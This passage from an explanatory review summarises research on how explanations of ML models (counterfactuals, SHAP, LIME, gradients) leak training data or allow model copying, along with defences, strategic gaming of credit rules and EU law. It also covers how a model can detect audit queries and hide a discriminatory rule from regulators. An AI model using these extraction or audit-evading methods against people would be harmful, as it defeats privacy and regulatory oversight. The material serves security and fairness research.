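For comparison, a copy trained on 8,059 labels without counterfactuals agreed with the original only 81 per cent of the time. This comparison may exaggerate how much the counterfactuals helped. The label-only copy classified people's actual incomes correctly in 76 per cent of cases, and about 76 per cent of the people in the Adult data earned $50,000 or less, so it may have learned little more than to put everyone in that group. If so, agreement of 84 per cent is only slightly better than a trivial copy could achieve, while 93 per cent is still a real success.

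These copies are approximate, but Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) showed in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* how to copy a decision tree exactly. In one example, the inputs are two features between 0 and 1. The attacker asks about the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and receives the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the tree must test that feature at 0.4. The attacker splits the square of inputs in two at that value and asks about the centre of each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same label, and the attacker doesn't need to split it further. When no parts remain, the copy gives the same answer as the original on every input. The method also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees.

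The number of queries can still be large. In the worst case, it grows with the product of the number of tests on each feature, because the tree may divide the inputs into a grid and the attacker has to query every cell. With ten tests on each feature, that means roughly a hundred queries for two features and roughly a hundred thousand for five. According to the 2026 review, in many of the experiments the method needed far fewer queries than the tree-copying attack by Tramèr and colleagues, often by orders of magnitude.

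The guarantee holds only if the service returns the nearest counterfactual inside whatever region the attacker specifies and reliably reports when there is none. This is demanding, since many tools look only for a reasonably close counterfactual. A service might let users restrict the search, though, because an applicant who cannot get younger, or cannot save more than a certain amount, would want to see only achievable changes. That option would make the explanations more useful, but it would also bring the service closer to meeting the attack's requirements.

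Attackers can also use LIME and SHAP explanations only to choose their next query. In *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an earlier paper by the three researchers who wrote the review, the attacker looks up which features mattered most for a record, changes one of them, and queries the model with the altered record. LIME's ranges help the attacker choose the new value, for example a humidity just past the point where it stops supporting a prediction about crops. SHAP values, as used in this attack, only show which feature to change, so the attacker has to guess how much to change it.

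An attack using SHAP made 1,000 queries to copy a logistic regression model on the Adult data, and the copy agreed with the original 99.8 per cent of the time. The saving is modest, since Tramèr and colleagues used scores to make an exact copy with 1,485 queries. For a decision tree, 1,000 queries gave 93.7 per cent agreement, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' tree attack took 18,323 to copy a tree exactly. The query counts for the older attacks come from earlier papers and were not measured under the same conditions. The SHAP attack treats SHAP values as a ranking and does not use the arithmetic that would reveal a linear model's weights in two exact queries, so its results are little guide to the most that SHAP can leak.

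### Identifying people in the training data

Some explanations show training records outright, as Papernot's method does when it finds similar training examples. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied a related method that returns the training records with the most influence on a prediction. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so someone who submits a neighbour's record may get it back and learn that it was in the training data. When the records had many features, the researchers could recover nearly all of the training data with carefully chosen queries. People from minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence.

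Gradients can indicate whether a record was in the training data, even though they contain no records. Shokri and colleagues measured how unevenly an explanation distributes influence across the features by its variance, here the sum of the squared differences between each entry and the average entry. A low variance suggests that the record was in the training data, because training moves the decision boundary away from the training examples. Slight changes to a record far from the boundary barely affect the prediction, so the entries of its gradient are small and cannot differ much from one another.

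In the lending model, the variance of the gradient is lower farther from the decision boundary. At (0.2, 0.4), on the boundary, the gradient of p is (0.25, 0.5), with a variance of 0.031. At (1, 1), well inside the approved region, the gradient is about (0.105, 0.210), with a variance of 0.0055. But the variance would not help reveal whether an applicant was in this model's training data, because a linear boundary with three parameters cannot adjust to individual applicants. Variance can reveal membership only if the model is flexible enough to fit its training data much better than new data.

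Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. The Texas model classified 98 per cent of its training records correctly but only 52 per cent of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on the Adult data and on records of diabetic patients. The Adult model's accuracy was 85 per cent on both training and new records. The attack also did poorly on two sets of photographs, even though those models were heavily overfitted, because the variance differed greatly from one image to the next.

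Shokri and colleagues found no sign that an explanation helped an attacker who could also calculate the model's loss on a record, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer. Loss alone is a strong clue to whether the record was in the training data. The explanation matters more when a service returns only a label and a gradient, or when the attacker doesn't know the correct answer.

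Counterfactuals allow a similar attack based on distance. According to *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023), training pushes the decision boundary away from members, so non-members tend to be closer to it and to their counterfactuals. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) uses this difference in an attack that needs one counterfactual per person. In the stronger version, the attacker trains similar models to learn which distances are typical of members and non-members.

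They concluded that the attack worked on multiple real and synthetic datasets. The detailed results in the 2026 review are more mixed. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit lines, with one method of generating counterfactuals, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 68 per cent of the time. When the attacker accepted false alarms for 1 per cent of non-members, the attack identified 5.13 per cent of members. In several tests on the Adult and diabetes data, it performed close to chance.

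The HELOC result is more serious than 5 per cent sounds. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attacker would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, and so be right about five times out of six. Most members would be safe, but the 51 could not know in advance that they would be identified. The results for the other datasets suggest that a lender should test its own model and its own method of generating counterfactuals, since it could not learn much about its own risk from any of these results.

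### How much of the leak comes from the explanation

A successful attack that uses explanations does not prove that the explanations caused the leak. The attacker might have done equally well with the predictions, or might simply have a better method. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday therefore compare the same attack with and without the explanation and call the difference marginal leakage:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

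Here M measures how well attack A succeeds, o is the prediction, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries allowed. If an attack on the same model identifies 58 per cent of members without explanations and 60 per cent with them, the marginal leakage from the explanations is 2 percentage points.

How much an explanation helps an attacker copy a model depends on what the service already reveals. If a lender reports exact scores, an attacker can copy its lending model with three queries, or one if the lender also returns a gradient. If the lender reports only labels, copying the model takes about twenty queries, or one if the lender also returns the nearest counterfactual. Adding counterfactuals to a label-only service therefore exposes the model much more than adding explanations to a service that already reports scores.

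Few studies isolate the effect of explanations on an attack. In one that did, copies of image models trained on both predictions and explanations were more accurate than copies trained on predictions alone, by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs. A membership attack from 2024 used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter and did much better than older attacks, but part of the gain came from sending many altered versions of each image. The attack still improved considerably when the researchers chose the parts without explanations, so a service could not prevent that part of the gain by withholding them.

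Richer explanations often leak more. Several counterfactuals are more useful to an attacker than one, and raw gradients are more useful than labels. But the review finds no general rule. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, helped attackers copy some image models but was less effective on CIFAR-10. The *AUTOLYCUS* attack did not work on images because LIME and SHAP values for single pixels contained too little information. Extra detail increases the risk if it preserves the information that a particular attack uses. An explanation can also be more useful to people and less useful to attackers, as when the lender names one change instead of two.

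### Five ways to get an explanation

The attacks described so far mostly assume that attackers get explanations by asking for them. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday found five routes in the 25 studies:

1. The service returns an explanation in response to the attacker's own query.
2. The attacker works one out from ordinary predictions, for example by running LIME against the service. Turning off the service's explanations does not prevent this.
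3. The attacker gets hold of an explanation produced for someone else, through a data breach or interception, or because that person shared it.
4. The attacker has internal access meant for training or debugging, and can see how each training record affected the model.
5. The owner publishes a simple model that imitates the original as a whole. Anyone can then study it without sending queries, and it can reveal membership more readily than the original does.

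The third route threatens people whose records were never in the training data. Suppose the refused applicant posts the lender's letter online after removing their name, income and savings, but leaves the SHAP values of −0.1 and −0.6 visible. An attacker who knows the weights and the averages can calculate that income was 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and savings were 0.5 − 0.6/2 = 0.2. This exact recovery requires a linear model and exact SHAP values. For other models, attackers can first send their own records to learn how inputs relate to SHAP values, then use this to infer someone else's inputs from their explanation. The review describes such an attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, in which neural networks were generally the most vulnerable.

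Removing a sensitive feature from the model does not always keep that information private. In another study that the review covers, the model never received people's race or sex, but attackers still inferred them from explanations because other features were correlated with them.

### What defences protect and what they cost

Differential privacy, the strongest of the defences for training data, mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs, the probability that the output falls in that set may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, an output with a 10 per cent probability without a given person's record must have a probability between about 9 and 11 per cent with it. An attacker who sees the output therefore learns very little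 about whether the person was included.

One way to achieve this is to add carefully measured noise while training the model. Explanations calculated only from such a model have the same protection, because no calculation on a private result can make it less private. But some explanations also use real records. LIME-style explanations, for example, may use a private dataset to describe the data near an applicant's record, and private training does not protect that dataset. In 2022, Patel, Shokri and Zick developed differentially private explanations, which protect the data used to build the explanation.

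The review cites evidence that the noise in private training can substantially damage both a model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, and can move the decision boundary in ways that make counterfactuals harder to act on. The training guarantee does not protect the person who receives an explanation, so the attack on the posted letter would still work. The model also remains easy to copy. If the lender had trained the lending model with differential privacy and the weights had come out as (1.1, 1.9), one gradient would reveal them. A separate proposal adds differential privacy to the generation of counterfactuals to make copying harder. In tests, attackers' results were close to what they would get without counterfactuals, and the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness.

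A less demanding approach is to alter only the explanations. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) first measure how much membership information an explanation method leaks at its default settings, using a stronger attack than earlier studies did. They then look for the settings that cause the leak and choose a remedy suited to the type of explanation, such as capping large values, hiding some entries, or adding noise. Capping makes sense against the variance-based attack because records near the boundary stand out by their large entries.

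Across 15 explanation methods for image models, these measures reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent and made the explanations at most 3.3 per cent less useful on average. This suggests that much of the leaked detail was not useful to users. At the lower end, however, more than half of the leakage remained. The tests also covered only membership inference, so they do not show whether the altered explanations still help someone copy a model or reconstruct a person's record. Noise that stops one attack may barely affect another. A different, simpler way of altering explanations, also covered in the review, changed the accuracy of copied image models by less than 0.7 percentage points. Attackers who can repeat a query may also be able to average the noise away, unless the service returns the same altered explanation each time.

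Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, try to protect the model instead of the training data. They consider models made of readable rules, such as "refuse if income is below $5,000". If the lender gave this rule as its reason, an attacker would learn the decision for everyone below that income. Their method adds further conditions that are true of the applicant, so a 19-year-old might hear that the lender refuses people with an income below $5,000 who are 20 or younger. This is correct but reveals much less about the rule. The method chooses conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the training data as possible, within a limit on its length. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the method repeats it instead of revealing something new.

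Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, with attackers who could send 2,000 queries. On two datasets, the attackers' copies of the model usually made more errors than when the lender gave the original rules as reasons, and sometimes about as many as when it gave no reasons. The benefit was less clear on the third. Every explanation was correct for everyone it covered, whereas rules produced by LIME wrongly covered 3 to 20 per cent of the applicants whom the model would have approved.

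This disadvantages applicants who want to know what to change. The 19-year-old may reasonably conclude that turning 21 would help, although age played no part in the decision. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but it would not tell applicants that a stated reason may have been irrelevant. Their explanation is faithful in that it never predicts a refusal that would not happen, but unlike a counterfactual, it is a poor guide to what would lead to approval. The method only slows down copying, as they acknowledge, and it is not designed to hide who was in the training data.

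Attackers can also get around a defence on one output by using another. MemGuard alters confidence scores to confuse membership attacks, but leaves explanations unchanged. Attacks that used explanations from a model protected by MemGuard still ranked a random member above a random non-member about 87 to 89 per cent of the time. A service that offers both scores and explanations therefore has to test them together.

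Query limits are even weaker for explanations than for scores. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs only a few hundred counterfactuals looks much like an ordinary customer. If an attack on the lending model needs only one counterfactual, no limit can stop it unless the lender stops explaining its decisions. To protect explanations made for other people, the lender can encrypt its stored letters, restrict which employees may open them and delete them after a fixed time. These measures protect applicants if someone breaks into the lender's files, but not if applicants post the letters themselves.

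## Published scoring rules and the people who adapt to them

A refusal letter posted online can help other applicants even if nobody uses it to copy the lender's model. If the letter gives low savings as the reason, the next applicant knows to show more savings. Transparency is difficult in credit scoring because applicants have the best claim to know the rule and also the most to gain from gaming it.

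Applicants who learn the rule can improve, for example by saving for a year, which raises both the measured feature and their chance of repaying. They can also game the rule by borrowing a cousin's money for an afternoon, which raises only the feature. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to count books when it admits pupils. Parents can then fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads.

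A change in a feature does not show whether a person has really improved or has only gamed the rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that a student who studies only to raise a test score still learns something. They also collect cases of gaming. After local officials in Colombia learned the rule for deciding who qualified for a public programme, the manipulation that followed was worth 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. After a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning them by 16 per cent in a later survey, to look poorer.

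### The game between lender and applicants

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game, which they call strategic classification. The lender moves first and publishes a rule. It has records of past applicants, and it knows what it costs people to change their features. The applicants know the rule and the costs, and each then decides whether to change anything. An applicant with features x chooses the new features x′ that maximise

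f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the value of the resulting decision and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. The lender scores a point for each decision that is right for the applicant's original features. The game therefore counts every change as gaming. If a refused applicant really did save for a year and then got the loan, the lender would lose a point.

Suppose that in the lending model approval is worth 1, refusal is worth 0, and changing one's features costs 2 per unit of distance. (Hardt and colleagues value refusal at −1, so in their version approval is worth 2 more than refusal.) Applicants will move only if crossing the boundary costs no more than 1, which means they must be within 0.5 of it. An applicant's distance from the boundary x1 + 2·x2 = 1 is the shortfall in the total divided by √5. The refused applicant at (0.4, 0.2) has a total of 0.8, which is 0.09 from the boundary,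 and can cross at a cost of 0.18. Even an applicant with no income and no savings is only 0.45 away and can cross at a cost of 0.89, so once the lender publishes this rule, it approves everybody.

The lender can anticipate this and move the boundary by 0.5, the furthest anyone is willing to move. The required total rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × √5, or about 2.118. Only applicants whose original total was at least 1 can reach the new boundary. After everyone has adapted, the lender approves exactly the people it would have approved if nobody had gamed the old rule.

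The correction is this simple because the boundary is straight and everyone faces the same costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to the easier task of finding a rule that no small change would improve. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for costs like those of the books, where each state has a price that doesn't depend on how the household reached it. Their method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

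### What honest applicants pay

An applicant with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.3 scores 1.2, which qualifies her for a loan under the original rule. Under the corrected rule, she must move about 0.41, to roughly (0.78, 0.67), at a cost of 0.82. The loan is worth 1 to her, so she still applies, but her net gain is only 0.18. She has to move because the lender cannot distinguish her from a less reliable applicant who has moved to the same point.

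Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs over all qualified people the social burden. They note that creditworthy Americans already do artificial things to raise their scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain time. In the lending model, the burden is easy to calculate if applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both features, so that a quarter of them are unqualified:

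| Total the lender requires | Unqualified people approved, as a share of all applicants | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 21% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.30 |
| 2.118 | 0% | 0.37 |

Milli and colleagues prove that a lender cannot avoid this trade-off if looking like a better risk always takes effort, larger improvements take more, and looking like a worse risk takes none. Under these conditions, any rule that is more accurate than the original once people have adapted also imposes a higher burden. The lending model does not strictly meet the conditions, because changes in every direction take effort, but it follows the same pattern. Milli and colleagues argue that a lender that took the burden seriously would usually settle somewhere between the original rule and the most accurate one. In this example the compromise is not very attractive, because a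 lender that requires 1.5 still approves most of the unqualified applicants.

The burden also falls unevenly. If the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) faces a cost of 3 per unit of change instead of 2, perhaps because she has no relatives with money to lend, reaching the boundary costs her 1.23, so she stays where she is and the lender refuses a qualified customer. Someone with no income or savings whose cost is only 1 per unit can reach the same boundary for 0.95 and get the loan. Milli and colleagues show that the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the institution makes its rule more accurate.

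### When a secret rule makes more mistakes

The lender could instead keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues thought this unreliable, since rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, went further and showed that secrecy can increase the lender's own errors. They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

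where f is the lender's rule and f̂ is what applicants believe the rule to be. The first term is the lender's error rate when people adapt to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they adapt to the real rule.

Suppose the lender requires 2.118 but tells nobody, and applicants conclude from their friends' results that the threshold is 2. The applicant at (0.6, 0.3) spends 0.72 to reach a total of 2, and the lender refuses her. If applicants are spread evenly as before, the real rule and the guess give different results for fewer than 6 per cent of them. But everyone who adapts stops just short of the real boundary, so the lender wrongly refuses 56 per cent of all applicants, whereas it would have made no mistakes with a published rule. A guess that is too high does less damage. If applicants believe the threshold is 2.4, the lender wrongly refuses 14 per cent, who thought a loan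 was out of reach, while others make changes they did not need.

Ghalme and colleagues also show that secrecy is certain to increase errors if it changes the decisions for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong, because it can only correct decisions that were already wrong. If the published rule is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 25 per cent, at most 10 per cent of applicants get a corrected decision and at least 15 per cent get a new wrong one. When the condition does not hold, secrecy can still increase errors, but it can also reduce them, because unqualified people who guess the rule wrongly may be kept out.

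The comparison assumes that the lender has already corrected its rule for well-informed applicants and does not know what its applicants believe about the rule. A lender that could predict their guesses could allow for them. If applicants knew nothing and changed nothing, the original threshold of 1 would work without burdening anyone, so the result does not favour publication over perfect secrecy. It applies to rules that are only partly known, which may well be the usual kind in credit scoring. In Germany, for example, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the country's secret credit score.

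Ghalme and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by running simulations with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results. When the samples were small, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and about half of qualified applicants were refused a loan they would have got under a published rule. Even with samples of 4,096 results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 4 points.

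The Prosper data also include applicants' social connections, so the researchers could model applicants who learned about the lending rule only from their own contacts. One applicant would have got a loan with her true figures, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, altered her figures and was refused. Secrecy in this setting does the most harm to people with few connections. However, the researchers simulated all of this behaviour, and they used Prosper's risk scores, rather than repayment, to determine which applicants were qualified.

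### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment that measured the downside of publishing a scoring rule. In the experiment, 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers modelled it on the apps that many Kenyans use to get small loans, which assess borrowers by their calls, texts and other phone activity. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid participants for resembling a certain kind of person. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, then about $10, if the app predicted that the participant had a high income.

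In the first stage, the app rewarded single behaviours, such as receiving calls, to find out how hard each was to fake. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs ½·c·d², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If a rule pays β per action, the best response is to change the behaviour by β/c. They estimated c, in cents, at about 0.035 for texts sent and 1.11 for calls received. A reward of 0.35 cents per action should produce about ten extra texts a week from a typical participant but only a third of an extra incoming call, so a rule that relies heavily on texts will largely measure who is trying to influence it.

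The researchers then compared two kinds of rule. For the standard kind, they used LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful features, and assumed that people's behaviour would not change. For the robust kind, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond and chose the weights accordingly. Both kinds used at most three features so that participants could read the rules on a small screen.

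Each week the app randomly determined which kind of rule each participant faced and whether they saw its formula. Participants who didn't see the formula knew only what the app was guessing and how much they could earn. The others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would pay. Nobody who had seen the formula for an outcome later received a challenge for the same outcome with the formula hidden (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix).

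Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23 per cent and that of the robust rules by 9.3 per cent. The estimate for the robust rules has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so their true loss could plausibly be between 1 and 18 per cent. The evidence that the robust rules lose less than the standard rules is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the difference.

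Robust rules are less accurate on people who are not gaming them, but apparently only slightly. For the rule that estimated income, the researchers' model of behaviour predicted a typical error under secrecy of $3.57 for the standard version and $3.58 for the robust one. With disclosure, the errors rose to $3.88 for the standard version and $3.59 for the robust one. The losses measured from what participants did, across all the challenges, were much larger than the model's predictions.

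The experiment also shows that raising a threshold is not enough, because some people are better at gaming than others. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, and people who called themselves tech-savvy had a slight advantage. A higher threshold, such as the lending model's 2.118, in effect subtracts the same amount from everyone's score, so it fully corrects for gaming only if everyone is equally good at it. Putting less weight on features that are easy to fake reduces the reward for being good at gaming.

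Nobody in the experiment could default, and the stakes were small. The rules also predicted poorly to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. Making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so the experiment could measure gaming but not real improvement. On the other hand, it may overstate the harm from disclosure because it compared published rules with rules that stayed secret, and in practice people eventually discover secret rules. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a digital lender's rule, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

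### What EU law requires a lender to explain

Lenders in the European Union cannot simply keep their scoring methods secret. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. She asked how the assessment worked, but Dun & Bradstreet Austria gave only limited explanations, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A court in Vienna then had to decide what the firm must tell her, and referred the question to the EU's highest court.

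The European Court of Justice ruled on automated credit assessments in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22). According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation a person receives must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. It must describe clearly and concisely "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It need not include the algorithm, and the Court considered that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation anyway, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

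A company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret cannot decide on its own to withhold it. It has to inform a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's summary of the ruling, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A judge can therefore examine the rule in private without every applicant seeing it. Buying scores from another firm does not help a lender avoid these rules. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

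Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a related right when organisations use high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give this right. The GDPR largely gives it for fully automated refusals, so Article 86 matters most when an employee makes the final decision based on a score.

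### Whether the required explanation enables gaming

An applicant can game a rule without knowing its weights if they know which of their own features to change and by how much. A statement of how different data would have changed the result can provide that information. When the lender tells the applicant at (0.4, 0.2) that savings of 0.3 would have been enough, this helps someone who intends to save, but it also helps someone who borrows from a relative to inflate their balance. So the explanation that best meets the Court's test also enables gaming, and keeping the formula secret does little to prevent this.

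The lender can control how it measures savings. If it looks at the balance on one day, the letter gives people a reason to borrow money for that day. If it averages the balance over twelve months, a borrowed sum has to stay in the account for most of a year to have the same effect, and for many people saving will be the cheapest way to follow the letter's advice. Averaging makes the system less usable, because an honest applicant who opened an account last month must wait, however reliable they are.

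A raised threshold is harder to explain than a well-chosen feature. Under the rule that requires 2.118, the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) would learn that she needs savings of 0.76. Yet the lender's model gives her a 55 per cent chance of repaying, which is above the 50 per cent at which the lender would approve her if nobody gamed the rule. To explain honestly the principles it applied to her, the lender would have to say that it is asking for more because it expects applicants to inflate their figures. She has not inflated hers, and she could reasonably challenge a refusal based on what other people might do. A lender that relies on features that are hard to fake needs a smaller margin and has less to justify to her.

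## Explanations used as a security check

Explanations can also show a lender's own staff that something has gone wrong. Suppose someone inside the lender's network intercepts the model's answers and changes "refused" to "approved" for a few friends. A loan officer who sees only that one word cannot tell which answers were altered. But if each answer comes with its sum (0.4 for income plus 0.4 for savings, against a required total of 1), the officer can see that 0.8 is not enough. The attacker could alter the sum as well, but would then have to make it agree with the applicant's file.

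McGraw and colleagues have such cases in mind when they say opaque systems are easier to attack. They add that people who do not understand a model often trust it too much and check its output less closely, so they are less likely to notice an attack. They present this as a risk to consider, not as a measured result. It is a good reason to explain models only if explanations help people catch attacks in practice.

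### Rejecting inputs that the training data do not support

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, designed a classifier whose explanations also serve as a defence against attacks. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. At every layer, the method finds the training images whose lists are closest to that of the new image (75 of them in one experiment). A photograph of a panda should have pandas as neighbours at every layer. If an attacker has altered the photograph so that the network classifies it as a school bus, its neighbours tend to be pandas in the early layers and buses in the later ones, because the effect of a small alteration grows with each layer.

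The method counts the neighbours that disagree with a proposed label and compares this count with the counts for held-back examples. Suppose the proposed label is "bus" and 60 of the 300 neighbours from a four-layer network are not buses. If only 3 per cent of the held-back examples had 60 or more disagreeing neighbours, the label gets a credibility of 0.03. The system picks the label with the highest credibility and can decline to answer if even that is low. Papernot connects the method with two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. It helps with psychological acceptability because people easily accept similar examples as a reason, and refusing unsupported inputs is a fail-safe default.

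In tests on altered pictures of traffic signs, an ordinary network classified 3 to 12 per cent correctly, depending on the attack, while the new method classified 14 to 75 per cent correctly. The new method still made many mistakes, but it gave most of the altered images a credibility below 0.5, whereas the ordinary network often gave its wrong answers a confidence above 0.9 under two of the three attacks. The new method was also better at recognising harmless inputs of a kind it was not trained on. When a model trained on digits was given letters, its average credibility was 6 per cent, compared with an average confidence of 33 per cent for the ordinary network.

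The neighbours can help engineers find the cause of a mistake. A popular image model labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and other researchers had used this as an example of bias related to skin colour. The ten nearest training images showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air, which suggested that the ball had contributed to the mistake. To test this, Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football. The label changed to "racket", and the nearest images now showed white tennis players on grass. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball had contributed to the mistake, though skin colour might have too.

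Using the method to block attackers makes a system less usable because it also rejects some legitimate inputs. Credibility compares an input with ordinary examples, so a system that rejects everything below 0.1 will reject up to about a tenth of legitimate inputs, and one that rejects everything below 0.5 will reject up to about half. It will reject fewer when most inputs are easy, as with neatly written digits.

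Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and had the training data. This attacker often had to change what the picture visibly showed in order to change the label. But *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) found the method much weaker against a stronger attack, and *AdvKnn* (2019) found that credibility did not reliably expose inputs designed with the method in mind. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) made the method much more robust by also training the network on adversarial examples, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell by about 13 per cent. The neighbours therefore seem more useful for finding mistakes than for stopping a determined attacker, and showing them to outsiders would expose training records.

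### What security analysts do with explanations

In intrusion detection, a model typically raises an alert and an analyst decides how to respond, so an explanation improves security only if it helps the analyst. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use, manage or build security tools. The researchers described four kinds of explanation for an alert about, say, a malicious file: the features that mattered most, the model's confidence, similar files, and the file's history in earlier attacks. For each kind, 14 to 16 participants thought it would help, although two said none of the four would meet their needs.

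Ten participants wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine to understand the attack. Confidence scores were popular for checking the model, but nobody mentioned them as a way to understand an attack. One manager suggested manually investigating every alert with a certainty below 70 per cent. One engineer described a use for similar examples that fits McGraw and colleagues' argument well. If the model flags network traffic today but let the same traffic through two weeks ago, the engineer would investigate the earlier traffic, which might reveal a break-in the model had missed.

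Participants also worried that explanations would create more work, and that a wrong one could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. False positives were already their main complaint about machine learning tools. Only four participants named resistance to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool, so few were considering that an attacker might manipulate the model's output, let alone its explanations.

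The interviews record what people expect from explanations but do not measure whether explanations help them catch more attacks. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested nine explanation methods on three security tasks and found that the methods often identified different features as important. Security experts found the explanations hard to use and to reconcile with what they knew. If two methods give different reasons for the same alert, the analyst cannot tell from the explanations alone which is right.

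### Models that hide their rule from the explanation

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let a regulator query it. The paper tests two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, in versions that depend on the model's answers to altered records. These are often unlike any real person's record (an applicant might have negative savings, for example), so the company can build a model that recognises them. The model applies the discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to the altered records, so the explanations can hide the discrimination.

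One of the hidden rules used only race to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. LIME ranked a meaningless feature as the most important for every defendant tested, and SHAP failed to rank race first for 84 per cent of them. For a rule that used only sex to classify German loan applicants, the figures were 91 per cent for LIME and 85 per cent for SHAP. SHAP was harder to deceive than LIME, and the models disguised to deceive it no longer agreed with the discriminatory rule on every real record.

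A regulator who simply counted real decisions by race would have noticed the hidden rule immediately, because it labelled every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else. Using several explanation methods may also help, because models designed to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP.

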